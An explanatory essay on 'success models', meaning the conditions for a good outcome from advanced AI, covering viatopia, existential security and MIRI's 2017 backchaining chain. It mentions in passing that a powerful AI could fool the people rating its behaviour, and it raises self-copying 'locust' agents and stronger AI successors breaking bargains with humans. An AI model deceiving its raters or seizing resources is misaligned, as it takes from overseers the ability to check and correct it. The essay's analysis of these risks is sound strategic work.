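# Explicit models of the conditions for a good outcome from advanced AI

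## What a success model is and why some want one first

Advanced AI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts, including superintelligence, which far exceeds that level. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) counted among such losses a civilisation that gains access to the resources of the cosmos but uses them for nothing beneficial, so survival alone is not enough for a good outcome.

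Some researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI want to begin by writing down what would have to be true for it to turn out well. They would then use this statement, called a success model, to derive research and policy. Critics reply that nobody understands the conditions well enough to write a useful model. They argue that a model written now may omit the most important conditions because nobody has thought of them yet, and that people who follow it may do damage more confidently than they would without it.

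### Forecasts, threat models and plans

A success model contains a list of conditions for a good outcome from advanced AI and an account of how they fit together. The name comes from LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this discussion. *AI Success Models*, an entry in the forum's index of topics, defines them as "proposed paths to an existential win via aligned AI", which are meant to be sketches rather than full designs. This definition is narrower than the first because it requires aligned AI. The broader definition also allows for a good outcome in which nobody builds advanced AI, which is what some people want.

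The term "success model" deliberately mirrors "threat model", which is a story of how a particular danger plays out. *Threat Models (AI)* gives the alignment researcher Rohin Shah's version, which explains how people come to build human-level AI and how that AI leads to catastrophe. A threat model identifies something to prevent, but preventing it doesn't show whether everything else will go well.

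The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published its scenario *AI 2027* as a forecast. Its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, is something close to a success model, and the group describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two kinds of work overlap more than those labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario makes the United States wise by stipulation, but every other country has to behave believably. The claim that China would accept a deal is therefore a forecast within a success model. So is the group's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a country hiding the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. The scenario's conditions have to fit together, because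 that decade limits how long the rest of the scenario can take. If inspectors could find only 80 percent of the chips, that time would presumably shrink and the later steps would have to change.

A plan sets out what one actor will do. *AI 2040* is subtitled "Plan A", but no single actor could carry it out, so it is not a plan in this sense. An actor can also have detailed plans without a success model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks that describe how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. But the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that all three had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risk, and gave none of them more than a D+ in that area. The reviewers worked from public material and a company survey, so they would have missed a strategy that a company did not disclose.

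Two related terms will come up often. A theory of victory describes a secure end state and a strategy for reaching it. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses "strategic parameters" for the uncertain features of the world that matter to AI governance, such as the speed of AI progress. Two people can agree on every condition in a success model and still favour different strategies because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Usage is loose across the field, and the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* starts from the observation that the field's debates often lack clarity over key terms.

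### Necessary, sufficient and helpful conditions

A campfire needs fuel, oxygen and heat. Each is necessary, but only enough of all three together is sufficient. Dry wood, for example, can sit in a shed for years without burning. A ring of stones is merely helpful, because it keeps the wind off but a fire can be lit without one.

Matches are necessary for a camper who has no other way to light a fire, but not for fire in general, because a lighter or a magnifying glass also supplies heat. A condition can therefore be necessary on one route to a goal and irrelevant on another, so a success model has to make clear whether each condition is necessary on every route or only on some.

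*What does success look like* gives reasons to doubt that alignment is either necessary or sufficient for a good outcome. One of its examples of success, though a meagre one in its author's view, is a permanent halt to AI progress, which would not require anyone to align an advanced system. The essay also raises the question of which values people should align an AI to if they could choose any, and solving the technical problem would not answer it. Alignment therefore looks necessary on many routes to success but not obviously sufficient on any, and anyone who assumes it is sufficient will stop work too early.

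### Reasoning forward and reasoning backward

In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill described two ways to find out what the transition to advanced AI requires. One is to model what happens once AI matches human performance at some crucial tasks, and see what problems arise over the next decade. The other is to imagine a later future that people would feel really good about, and work backward to how we might fail to reach it.

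In his own forward reasoning, MacAskill supposes that AI produces a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, while human decision-making stays as slow as it is now. If the last century had happened at that speed, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. He expects governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies do, and concludes that helping people to rely on AI advice sooner is among the most important things to work on. This reasoning starts from things people can observe, but becomes less certain with each step.

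Reasoning forward also has no natural place to stop. Bostrom used chess as an example in the 2014 talk. A chess program cannot calculate to the end of the game, so it looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and scores the position it reaches by rough features such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. Those features work because masters have played an enormous number of games. Nobody has been through a transition to advanced AI, so a researcher who reasons forward to a world where two governments jointly control the chip supply has no tested way of scoring it.

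Backward reasoning offers a standard for the score, since a position is good if the wanted future is reachable from it. Backchaining means doing this systematically, by starting from the wanted outcome, asking what would bring it about, and asking the same of each answer until reaching something a person can do today. The camper wants a fire, which needs heat, which needs a working match, so the camper should keep the matches dry this afternoon.

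MacAskill's version is slightly different. Asking how one could miss a good future turns up necessary conditions, while asking what would bring it about is a search for sufficient ones, which is harder. Both run into trouble at the starting point. Of a society that humans share with trillions of AI beings, MacAskill admitted: "I have no clue what that good society looks like." (MacAskill's way round this is to aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which people could still reach a near-best future.)

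### Bostrom's argument from perplexity

Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote a little of *AI 2040*, argues bluntly for starting with a model. It calls proposals to regulate more, regulate less or react as things come up inadequate because "you need to know what you're aiming for". This is too strong as a general rule. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine views of how the transition might succeed and finds that better cybersecurity at AI developers looks desirable on almost all of them, so nobody has to choose among the nine before working on it. But a larger American lead over China looks less valuable on the views that try to preserve an international balance of power. The case for a model is strongest for policies like this, whose value depends more on which view one holds.

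*What does success look like* argues that a community that only tries to avoid failures will spread its effort badly, because people have to avoid every path to failure but need to achieve only one path to success. This contrast is slightly misleading, since a path counts as a success only if no fatal failure occurs along it. But choosing a path does make some failures irrelevant. For example, a world that has permanently halted AI progress doesn't need to work out how to oversee superintelligence.

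Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a more careful argument in its last chapter, which is about what to do when nearly everything about the future of AI is uncertain. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, outlines the argument. A discovery lets people know something sooner than they otherwise would. This matters little for much of mathematics and philosophy but a great deal for AI safety, so the time-sensitive questions should come first. Bostrom favours projects that are good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and that yield a lot for the effort. Strategic analysis meets both criteria, as does building capacity, which means assembling capable people and informed donors who can respond to new information.

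The argument for having a success model first depends most on a premise that *A Case for Strategy Research* (Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2019) quotes: "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign". A parameter's sign is whether increasing it makes things better or worse.

A calculation shows why it matters so much whether a project does good or harm. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. A donor who funds it without knowing which can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units of good. If an analyst first finds out which, the donor funds the project only if it does good, and can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 units. The difference of 4 units is the value of information, meaning how much better a choice is expected to be if one learns something first. If the project were certain to do good,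 with only the amount in doubt and no rival use for the money, the donor would fund it either way and the analysis would be worth nothing.

But real analysts make mistakes. Suppose this one identifies the right sign with probability *q* in either case. Following the advice then yields an expected 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 4, which beats the 2 expected without advice only if *q* is above 0.6. An analyst who is right six times in ten therefore adds nothing, even if the advice is free. So Bostrom's argument works only if people are perplexed about the signs but can become less perplexed by thinking, and the second condition is harder to believe the more perplexed they are.

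Bostrom's talk of the same year, on "crucial considerations", gives some reason for worry here. A crucial consideration is an idea that would overturn one's conclusions about where to direct effort, as when a hiker fine-tuning a route discovers that the compass magnet has come loose. In one example, Bostrom asks whether to fund nanotechnology. It would have wonderful applications, but terrorists could use it for weapons. If responsible people don't develop it, someone less responsible will, but the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare. The verdict reverses six times in all, and Bostrom sees no clear reason to think that the reversals end there. This is a good argument for analysing before acting, but it also suggests that one round of analysis can leave us about as unsure as before whether an action would do good or harm.

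A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* questioned a different premise, the preference for projects that are good in many scenarios over those that are best in expectation. To the commenter, this looked like an unjustified dislike of uncertainty. The preference could make sense if people habitually overrate the benefits of what they do and underrate the harms, which the commenter found plausible but thought Bostrom had not argued for.

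### Strategy before tactics

Rozendal and colleagues expanded Bostrom's brief remark into a fuller case covering existential risks in general. They wrote it for Convergence, an organisation founded to do strategy research, so they had a stake in its conclusion. They distinguish values research, which is about what to care about, from strategy research, which is about how best to achieve a high-level goal, for example how to divide resources among existential risks. Tactics research is about how to carry out part of the resulting strategy, such as how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI. A success model belongs at the level of strategy.

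On this account, people who skip that level still have a model, but it is implicit and nobody has examined it. One example is "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that", and acting on it can do harm.

Their case assumes that the community roughly knows its goal and is unlikely to change it. This holds well enough if the goal is to reduce existential risk, but much less well if it is to reach a positive future, if MacAskill is right about how little anyone knows of what that would be. They also assume that the field lacks strategic clarity. Their test for clarity is whether people know who the relevant actors are, which actions are available, how the future might develop from those actions, which plans are good and how to rank them, and that no important consideration is missing. In 2019 they found only a basic understanding of each. Nobody can confirm the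 last item by inspecting their own list of considerations.

The missing knowledge must also be obtainable with reasonable effort. The authors cite past successes as evidence that it is, such as the separate realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. Those were discoveries of dangers, so they are weaker evidence that anyone can discover the conditions for success.

The authors also argue that acting too early is riskier than analysis. Approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching the right ones clumsily, could make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously, and the damage might be hard to undo. Strategic advice is more general and further from being carried out, so there are more chances to catch a mistake. But this comparison holds only if other people don't act in the meantime. The authors concede that someone else's irreversible move can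 force a response based on poor information, and that researchers who overstate the uncertainty may restrain careful actors while careless ones take the lead.

All of this also takes time, and the case for it has weakened on that point since 2019. The authors accepted that the sooner human-level AI is likely to arrive, the stronger the argument for acting on one's best current guess, but they were reluctant to assume it would arrive soon. By 2025, MacAskill took seriously the possibility that it would arrive within three to five years. The Future of Life Institute described the first half of 2026 as a turning point in capabilities, citing an Anthropic system that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

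Rozendal and colleagues argue for putting strategy research first, but only in a fairly mild sense. They expected the value of research at each level to follow an S-curve, growing slowly at the start, then fast, then flattening as the remaining questions become intractable or too detailed. They proposed this curve without fitting it to data. They used it to advise where the next researcher or dollar should go, which in 2019 they thought was strategy. They still wanted some tactics research and even some implementation to continue in the meantime, partly because trying things can clear up strategic questions.

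One commenter on the article asked why strategy research should be valuable, "given our fundamental lack of predictive ability" in most of the domains concerned. The reply was that getting better at prediction requires strategy research. That reply works only if strategy research improves prediction, which the commenter doubted. Settling the question would take a record of strategic predictions that could be checked against events.

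## Which outcome the model should aim at

Anyone who reasons backward from a good outcome of advanced AI first has to decide what would count as one. People have given three main kinds of answer. The least demanding is existential security, a state in which existential risk is negligible and stays so. The most demanding is a full description of an ideal society. In between is MacAskill's viatopia, a state that only has to keep a near-best future within reach.

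The choice of target changes which conditions the model includes. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could provide security against AI, but it would be a poor intermediate state if nobody could ever lift it, and it would rule out any ideal society that relies on superintelligence. The intermediate state looks like the best of the three targets because it takes less knowledge to describe than an ideal society does, and it excludes many futures that are safe but bad. But its supporters have said much less about how to reach it or how to tell when it has been reached.

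### How much security is enough

Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, writing for Convergence Analysis in 2024, say that an end state for AI governance must reduce existential risk to a negligible level and keep it there, or lower, for a very long time. The end state should also keep humanity's options open, so that nobody locks in a dystopia or even a safe but mediocre world. They deliberately leave human flourishing out of their description, because the end state only has to preserve the chance of it.

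Nuclear weapons show how strict these criteria are. No country has used one in war since 1945, and mutually assured destruction, in which any attacker can expect devastating retaliation, may be a large part of the reason. Katzke and Bullock still don't count this as existential security, because deterrence works only while the nuclear powers behave more or less rationally.

They require lasting low risk because small yearly risks accumulate. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000.

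If the risk starts at 1 percent but shrinks by a tenth each year, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on, the yearly risks never add up to more than 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The chance of surviving for ever is the product of the yearly chances of survival, 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × ..., or about 90 percent. This chance is much lower if the risk shrinks more slowly. With a decline of only a hundredth each year, the yearly risks add up to 1, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 37 percent.

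Katzke and Bullock conclude that any non-negligible risk is unsustainable, because over enough time a catastrophe becomes almost certain. This is true of a constant risk, but it can take a very long time. If the risk is one in a million every year, the chance of catastrophe over ten thousand years is about 1 percent, and it's hard to see why a civilisation should give up much to lower it further.

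Their own threshold, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is surprisingly lax by comparison. If the risk is constant, an expected 500 years means a risk of 0.2 percent a year and an 18 percent chance of catastrophe in the first century, which few people would call negligible. Their definition allows the risk to be negligible either indefinitely or only for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully, and the threshold makes more sense for the second case.

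These criteria concern only risk from AI. A state could meet them and still leave people exposed to nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent. If two strategies did equally well against AI risk, Katzke and Bullock might therefore prefer the one that gave people the benefits of advanced AI sooner.

### Why survival is not the only thing to raise

A secure world could still be disappointing. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill distinguishes two quantities. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe that would leave the future worth roughly nothing. Flourishing is how good the future will be if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, approximates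 the expected value of the future as the product of the two, *S* × *F*.

MacAskill's illustration sets *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, so the future is worth 0.08 of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

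The figure of 36 compares complete solutions to two enormous problems, and nobody is close to solving either completely. On these numbers, one more percentage point of *S* (survival) adds 0.001 to the value of the future, while one more point of *F* (flourishing) adds 0.008, eight times as much. The ratio rises to 36 for complete solutions because *F* has 90 points left to gain and *S* has only 20. Working on survival would still be better if a year's work could raise *S* by more than eight times as much as it could raise *F*. MacAskill regards the doubt about whether anyone can raise *F* as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value.

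The answer also depends on the starting estimates. If humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving, and would be expected to achieve half of its potential value if it did, solving survival would add 0.4 of that potential value in expectation, while solving flourishing would add 0.1. MacAskill's conclusion holds only if one is fairly optimistic about survival and very pessimistic about what follows.

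Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026) gives MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse's reasons for this pessimism. A civilisation could be rich and peaceful but contain a moral catastrophe that it fails to notice, perhaps in how it treats digital minds. It could turn Earth into a paradise and never settle the rest of the reachable universe. The value of a future might also be the product of many factors, in which case a world that scores 0.9 on each of ten factors achieves only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of its potential value.

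Much of this depends on contestable ideas about value. If the ten factors contribute separately and should be averaged, the same world scores 0.9. Someone who thinks a lasting paradise on Earth would be nearly as good as possible will also put *F* close to 1 for many futures that MacAskill puts close to 0. For that person, existential security is nearly enough for a good outcome, provided that such a paradise usually follows. Someone who shares MacAskill's estimates needs a target that also covers the quality of the future.

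### Viatopia and the goods it requires

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues for aiming at a waystation, which he calls viatopia, rather than trying to describe the best future, because people can often recognise a good waystation without knowing their final destination. A teenager with no idea what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from calamity, in which humanity works out what the most flourishing society would be. This is now one possible form of viatopia.

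He argues against utopianism, the attempt to work out an ideal society and then aim for it, because of its record. Plato's *Republic* and many later utopias look dystopian to modern readers, although their writers were confident in them. So people designing a utopia today should expect their descendants to be just as appalled by theirs.

Instead of aiming at a particular outcome, society could solve its most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees a lot in favour of this approach, but doubts that it would work during a transition that brings many huge problems at once. For example, governments may have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain time for better security and coordination. If they only rank problems by urgency, they have no good way to choose, and may take short-term gains at the expense of the long term.

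MacAskill describes what viatopia contains by borrowing an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's *societal* primary goods are things that would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to reap gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. To help it steer, he adds, a society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, make decisions in ways that help people get what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these conditions. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

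In an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that piecemeal reformers would plausibly pursue the same primary goods, and asked for a case where the two approaches recommend different actions. The objection seems right for abundance, science and preventing war, but the approaches differ more on the steering conditions. MacAskill's suggestions elsewhere in the *Better Futures* series, as Brobin summarises them, include delaying the use of resources in space and making important treaties explicitly temporary. A reformer looking for the worst current problem would have little reason to start with either, because nobody is yet suffering from a bad division of resources in space.

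But the list doesn't settle MacAskill's own example of whether to speed AI up or slow it down. It includes both abundance, which is a reason to speed up, and very low catastrophic risk, which is a reason to slow down. To choose, people would need to know how much of one good to give up for the other, and that may well depend on which future they want. The teenager faces the same problem when choosing between medical school and a conservatory.

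### Popper's case for piecemeal reform

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument for solving problems one at a time in two works from the 1940s, *The Poverty of Historicism* and *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that society is too complex for anyone to foresee the full effects of changing it, and that larger changes have more unexpected effects. Planners who try to remodel all of society will therefore end up improvising. They will also struggle to learn from the results, because nobody can tell which effect came from which change when many institutions change together. Reformers who alter one institution to reduce a specific evil, such as unemployment, can see the result and adjust.

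Popper was equally worried about power. People don't behave as a grand plan requires, so the planners try to remould them, which takes enormous power. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, quotes Popper as writing that using a blueprint to realise an ideal state "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Such rulers tend to silence critics, including those who could tell them the plan is failing. They also find it easy to excuse present misery as necessary for a better future.

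Even Popper found it hard to tell piecemeal reform from utopian reform in practice. When he wrote these books, he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though they now look like standard examples of utopian reform.

His point about learning is a strong argument against building an ideal society in one go, but it assumes that people survive their mistakes. If one experiment with superintelligence goes badly enough, nobody will be left to adjust the institution. Trial and error therefore works only if people already have some protection against existential catastrophe, which is an argument for including existential security in the target. Trial and error is also harder if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, because by the time a reform shows its effects ten years later, the conditions it was designed for will no longer exist.

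The point about power applies to existential security, even though its goal is only to prevent a catastrophe. Katzke and Bullock estimate that an indefinite worldwide halt to AI development, one of the three strategies they discuss, would need unprecedented global coordination and strong international control over computing power. Such a halt would involve the kind of central authority that Popper feared.

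Popper's objections apply less to viatopia, at least as a description. He valued liberal democracies largely because they can correct their mistakes peacefully, and most of MacAskill's steering conditions are ways of keeping that ability. In that sense Popper also had an intermediate target. But his objections would apply fully to an attempt to establish all of MacAskill's conditions at once, worldwide.

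### Sen's comparisons and the danger of local improvement

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen questions the need for an ideal on different grounds. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that choosing between two policies requires comparing them with each other, and that a theory of the perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Knowing that Everest is the world's highest mountain doesn't help anyone tell whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. People also can't simply rank options by how closely they resemble the ideal. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture contains more red.

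The wine example shows why treating a success model as a checklist can mislead. A world that meets nine of ten conditions may be worse than one that meets five, if the nine include building superintelligence and the missing one is being able to control it.

The usual reply to Sen is that a series of local improvements can lead away from the best state people could reach. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued along these lines in 2010, also using mountains as an example. He argued that climbers who want to reach the highest peak shouldn't care much which of two lesser peaks is higher, unless both are equally good routes to the top. MacAskill has a similar worry about short-term gains.

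Suppose a society scores 50 on a scale of how well things are going. One policy would raise it to 60 immediately but leave it unable ever to pass 70. Another would lower it to 45 for a decade and then let it climb to 90. Anyone who compares the results a year from now will pick the first policy. Anyone who compares the whole paths and cares about the later years will pick the second, and can do so without any idea of what a society at 100 would be like. The reply is therefore a good objection to short-sighted comparison but not to most of Sen's claim, since people need to know roughly where each policy leads but don't need a picture of the ideal.

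With advanced AI, nobody can forecast the 70 or the 90, which is the best reason for having an intermediate target. People might still be able to judge whether a policy leaves society well informed, able to coordinate and free to change course, and use those features as a stand-in for the forecast. This works only if societies with those features tend to reach better outcomes, which is plausible but untested. Sen's argument is also less damaging to viatopia than to utopia, because viatopia is a way of comparing paths and doesn't require a description of where the best one ends.

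### What happened when experts tried to describe a good future

In July 2025, David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the first of the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshops, which are about what could follow artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area). An equilibrium here is a state of the world that would persist because nothing in it pushes hard towards a different state.

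Several talks were about why a good outcome might not last. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts", agents that want to use all available resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Good values can be a handicap in such a contest. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded Carlsmith's point that some of the handicap comes from the values themselves, for example from moral rules against using certain means. Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly, and Liam Patell replied with a model in which two competing states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves welfare. It's unclear how reassuring this is, since the model covers only two states.

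In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI", and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This was one organiser's opinion, not a joint finding. Duvenaud also regretted not having asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future. According to the list of recordings in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, ten of the thirteen talks ran for between five and eight minutes, too short to set out a design for civilisation. The workshop is therefore better evidence that these experts had no convincing story ready than that no such story exists.

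After the second workshop, in San Diego that December, one organiser reported that there were still no good answers to how the world could be pleasant for humans after AGI, although participants had begun to agree on some useful ways to approach the problem. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement for the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, asks more explicitly which good stable states people might hope to reach. It lists a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future".

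*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts published visions into five overlapping clusters. One future could combine several of them.

| Vision | How it would work | What has to be true | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Rapid growth and better tools for bargaining make cooperation pay more than conflict | People care more about absolute gains than about rank, and defence is cheaper than attack | What prevents a last scramble for power before the abundance arrives |
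| Liberal pluralism | Groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, and anyone can leave | Leaving remains possible even when some actors are vastly more capable than others | Who enforces the right to leave, and how anyone could leave the enforcer |
| Waypoint futures, including viatopia | People keep options open and reflect before committing | What they learn is worth the delay | Becoming safe may itself take irreversible decisions |
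| Cosmic bargains | Humans accept a limited share of the universe in a deal with AI successors | Humans have leverage, or the AIs have their own reasons to make a deal | Why a much stronger party would keep its word |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer | AI can do this without distorting what people want | How to check the answer |

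The survey distinguishes visions that specify a destination, such as a cosmic bargain, from those that specify a process for producing good outcomes, such as liberal pluralism. A process is safer for people who don't know what to aim for, since it can succeed even if the resulting world looks unfamiliar. The author favours liberal pluralism largely for this reason. Spreading the wrong values across the universe could be impossible to undo, whereas the main drawback of going slowly is lost time.

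People's preferences among the visions also depend on beliefs that have little to do with what they find attractive. Someone who fears that terrorists will misuse AI may accept more concentrated power, while someone who fears a permanent dictatorship will want power spread widely. It also matters whether people expect attack or defence to be easier, and whether they think there are moral truths that a capable enough reasoner could discover. So two people who seem to disagree about the target may agree on what would be good but disagree about what would be stable.

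The gap in the waypoint row is the most serious problem for viatopia. To reach very low risk, people may have to decide how to govern the world, who may settle space and which AI systems to deploy. Those are the large, hard-to-reverse decisions that the period of reflection was supposed to inform. Keeping options open may also require a permanent rule against permanent rules. The survey suggests constitutions as a partial answer, because they are hard but not impossible to amend. That helps with the permanent rule, but not with a decision that no amendment could reverse, such as releasing a superintelligent system.

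Almost all of these visions describe a stable world without explaining how to reach it. They skip the period in which AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for coordinating don't exist yet, and it is unsettled who will hold power. That omission could be serious, because most of the risk may fall in those years. In the earlier calculation, where the yearly risk started at 1 percent and shrank by a tenth each year, the total chance of catastrophe was about 10 percent, and nearly nine-tenths of it fell in the first twenty years.

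## Working backward from the outcome to its conditions

Backchaining continues until it reaches something people can do today, so it has to cover the dangerous years that most visions of a good future skip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, published such a chain in a December 2017 fundraising post to show donors how its research might contribute to a good future (MIRI, 2017). For each outcome, MIRI asked, "What is the likeliest way that the outcome in question might occur?"

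The chain has eight links, and the last is close to what MIRI was already researching. People have a reason to stop when working backward leads them to their own work, although that doesn't make the chain wrong.

### The eight links

The chain starts from good long-run outcomes. MIRI wanted humanity to work out the best possible future for all sentient beings and bring it about, but admitted it could say very little with confidence about that future. It expected anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of the best future to make catastrophic mistakes. This view assumes people could find out which futures are best if they had more time.

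They would therefore need a stable period in which to gather knowledge and abilities. MIRI's examples were decision-makers with better judgement and a full solution to alignment for AI systems that act entirely on their own. The assumption is that people would use the time well, and that whatever keeps the period stable wouldn't itself lock in a bad future. (Viatopia has the same problem.)

The acute risk period has to end before a stable period can begin. MIRI thought that AGI might well carry a significant chance of existential catastrophe within a few decades, and that people who made irreversible decisions under that time pressure would make them catastrophically badly. Decisions about the long run should therefore wait until the immediate danger has ended. This assumes that the two can be separated, but whoever ends the danger may gain a lot of power over what follows.

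MIRI expected people to need a risk-mitigating technology to end it. MIRI saw several plausible candidates but named none. This step assumes that laws and treaties could not end it without such a technology, and the post gives no argument for this.

MIRI thought the technology would most likely come from AGI directed at limited tasks. It assumed that AGI would arrive before anything else that could end the acute risk period, and that safely automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough. It left open whether the developer would be a small startup, a multinational collaboration or something in between.

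The AGI would have to be aligned and minimal, meaning no more capable than those tasks required. MIRI expected alignment to be very hard, and each extra capability to make it harder. A commenter on *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a document by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubted that an AI is easier to align if its tasks are limited. The commenter argued that even if the task is only to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects, it is complicated to specify which side effects are undesirable, whereas the goals of a given agent might have a short mathematical description. Yudkowsky replied that learning what humans want is much harder, because developers would have to extrapolate from data gathered while the AI was still weak, and because a powerful AI could fool the people rating its behaviour.

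MIRI thought two things together would explain such a success. One was that an adequate project had a large enough lead in AGI to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed that no adequate project existed in 2017. The other was that this project understood its own system. Its developers would have to account for all of the system's advanced reasoning, much as the designers of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. They would also have to write down and check every assumption behind their claim that the system was safe, and make only changes that kept it understandable.

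This understanding would in turn require leading developers to steer early towards designs that people can align. MIRI assumed that developers could not align most approaches to AGI afterwards without delays of several years. Its research aimed to make this steering easier.

The chain therefore splits into two conditions near the end, and MIRI traced only one of them back to work it could do. It asked what would give a project a good understanding of its system, but not what would bring an adequate project into existence. If this route requires both, good designs would not be enough without an adequate project.

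### A likeliest path is not a list of requirements

MIRI wrote that humanity "needs" a stable period and that it expected a risk-mitigating technology "to be necessary", but it called AGI only the "likeliest" way to get that technology in time. The later steps in the chain are therefore requirements only for people who take the AGI route, which MIRI's wording makes easy to miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that technology built by AGI ends the acute risk period in 60 percent of the futures that go well, and an international agreement ends it in the other 40 percent. Someone who asks for the most likely way to end that period will choose AGI and conclude that success requires a minimal aligned system, an adequate project and early steering, even though 40 percent of the good futures have none of these.

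Asking the question one step at a time can even miss the most likely complete path. Suppose AGI accounts for 60 percent of the good futures, divided equally among those where a startup, a large company or a multinational collaboration builds it, and the only workable kind of agreement accounts for the other 40 percent. The questioner first chooses AGI over an agreement, then chooses one of the three builders, and ends up with a 20 percent path instead of the 40 percent one. This result depends on how finely one divides each route, since someone could also split the agreement into several versions, which is a good reason not to read too much into "most likely".

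In a footnote, MIRI wrote that paths to good outcomes outside its chain were less probable, but still probable enough that the global community should put some resources into them. So MIRI can't have considered every link necessary. A donor who missed the footnote could reasonably have concluded that work on treaties was pointless.

Other readers took the chain for MIRI's own plan, which would have meant that MIRI intended to build AGI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* (2018) explained that the chain was what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world" if things went well, and that MIRI expected to help with one link. Because the forecast assumed success, it implied nothing about how likely success was. The clarification also corrected a misreading of "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", which had led some people to think that MIRI was recommending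 as little safety work as possible. MIRI wanted developers to put enormous effort into safety and to keep the system's capabilities low.

A MIRI employee, commenting on Yudkowsky's document, complained that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment relied on unrealistically optimistic assumptions, such as that the first powerful systems would be safe by default. The employee preferred research that would probably fail but, if it succeeded, would help a lot in the most likely circumstances. This is a decent argument for asking about the most likely path to a good outcome when choosing what to research, since doing so makes it harder to assume problems away, but it doesn't show that the links in that path are necessary conditions.

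### Making one link checkable

The adequate project is the vaguest of the conditions. The 2017 post describes it with phrases such as "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good", which almost any AI company would apply to itself. Yudkowsky had made these phrases more precise in a November 2017 document, written after an AI researcher asked him to list the qualities of a good project, but MIRI didn't release it until 2022.

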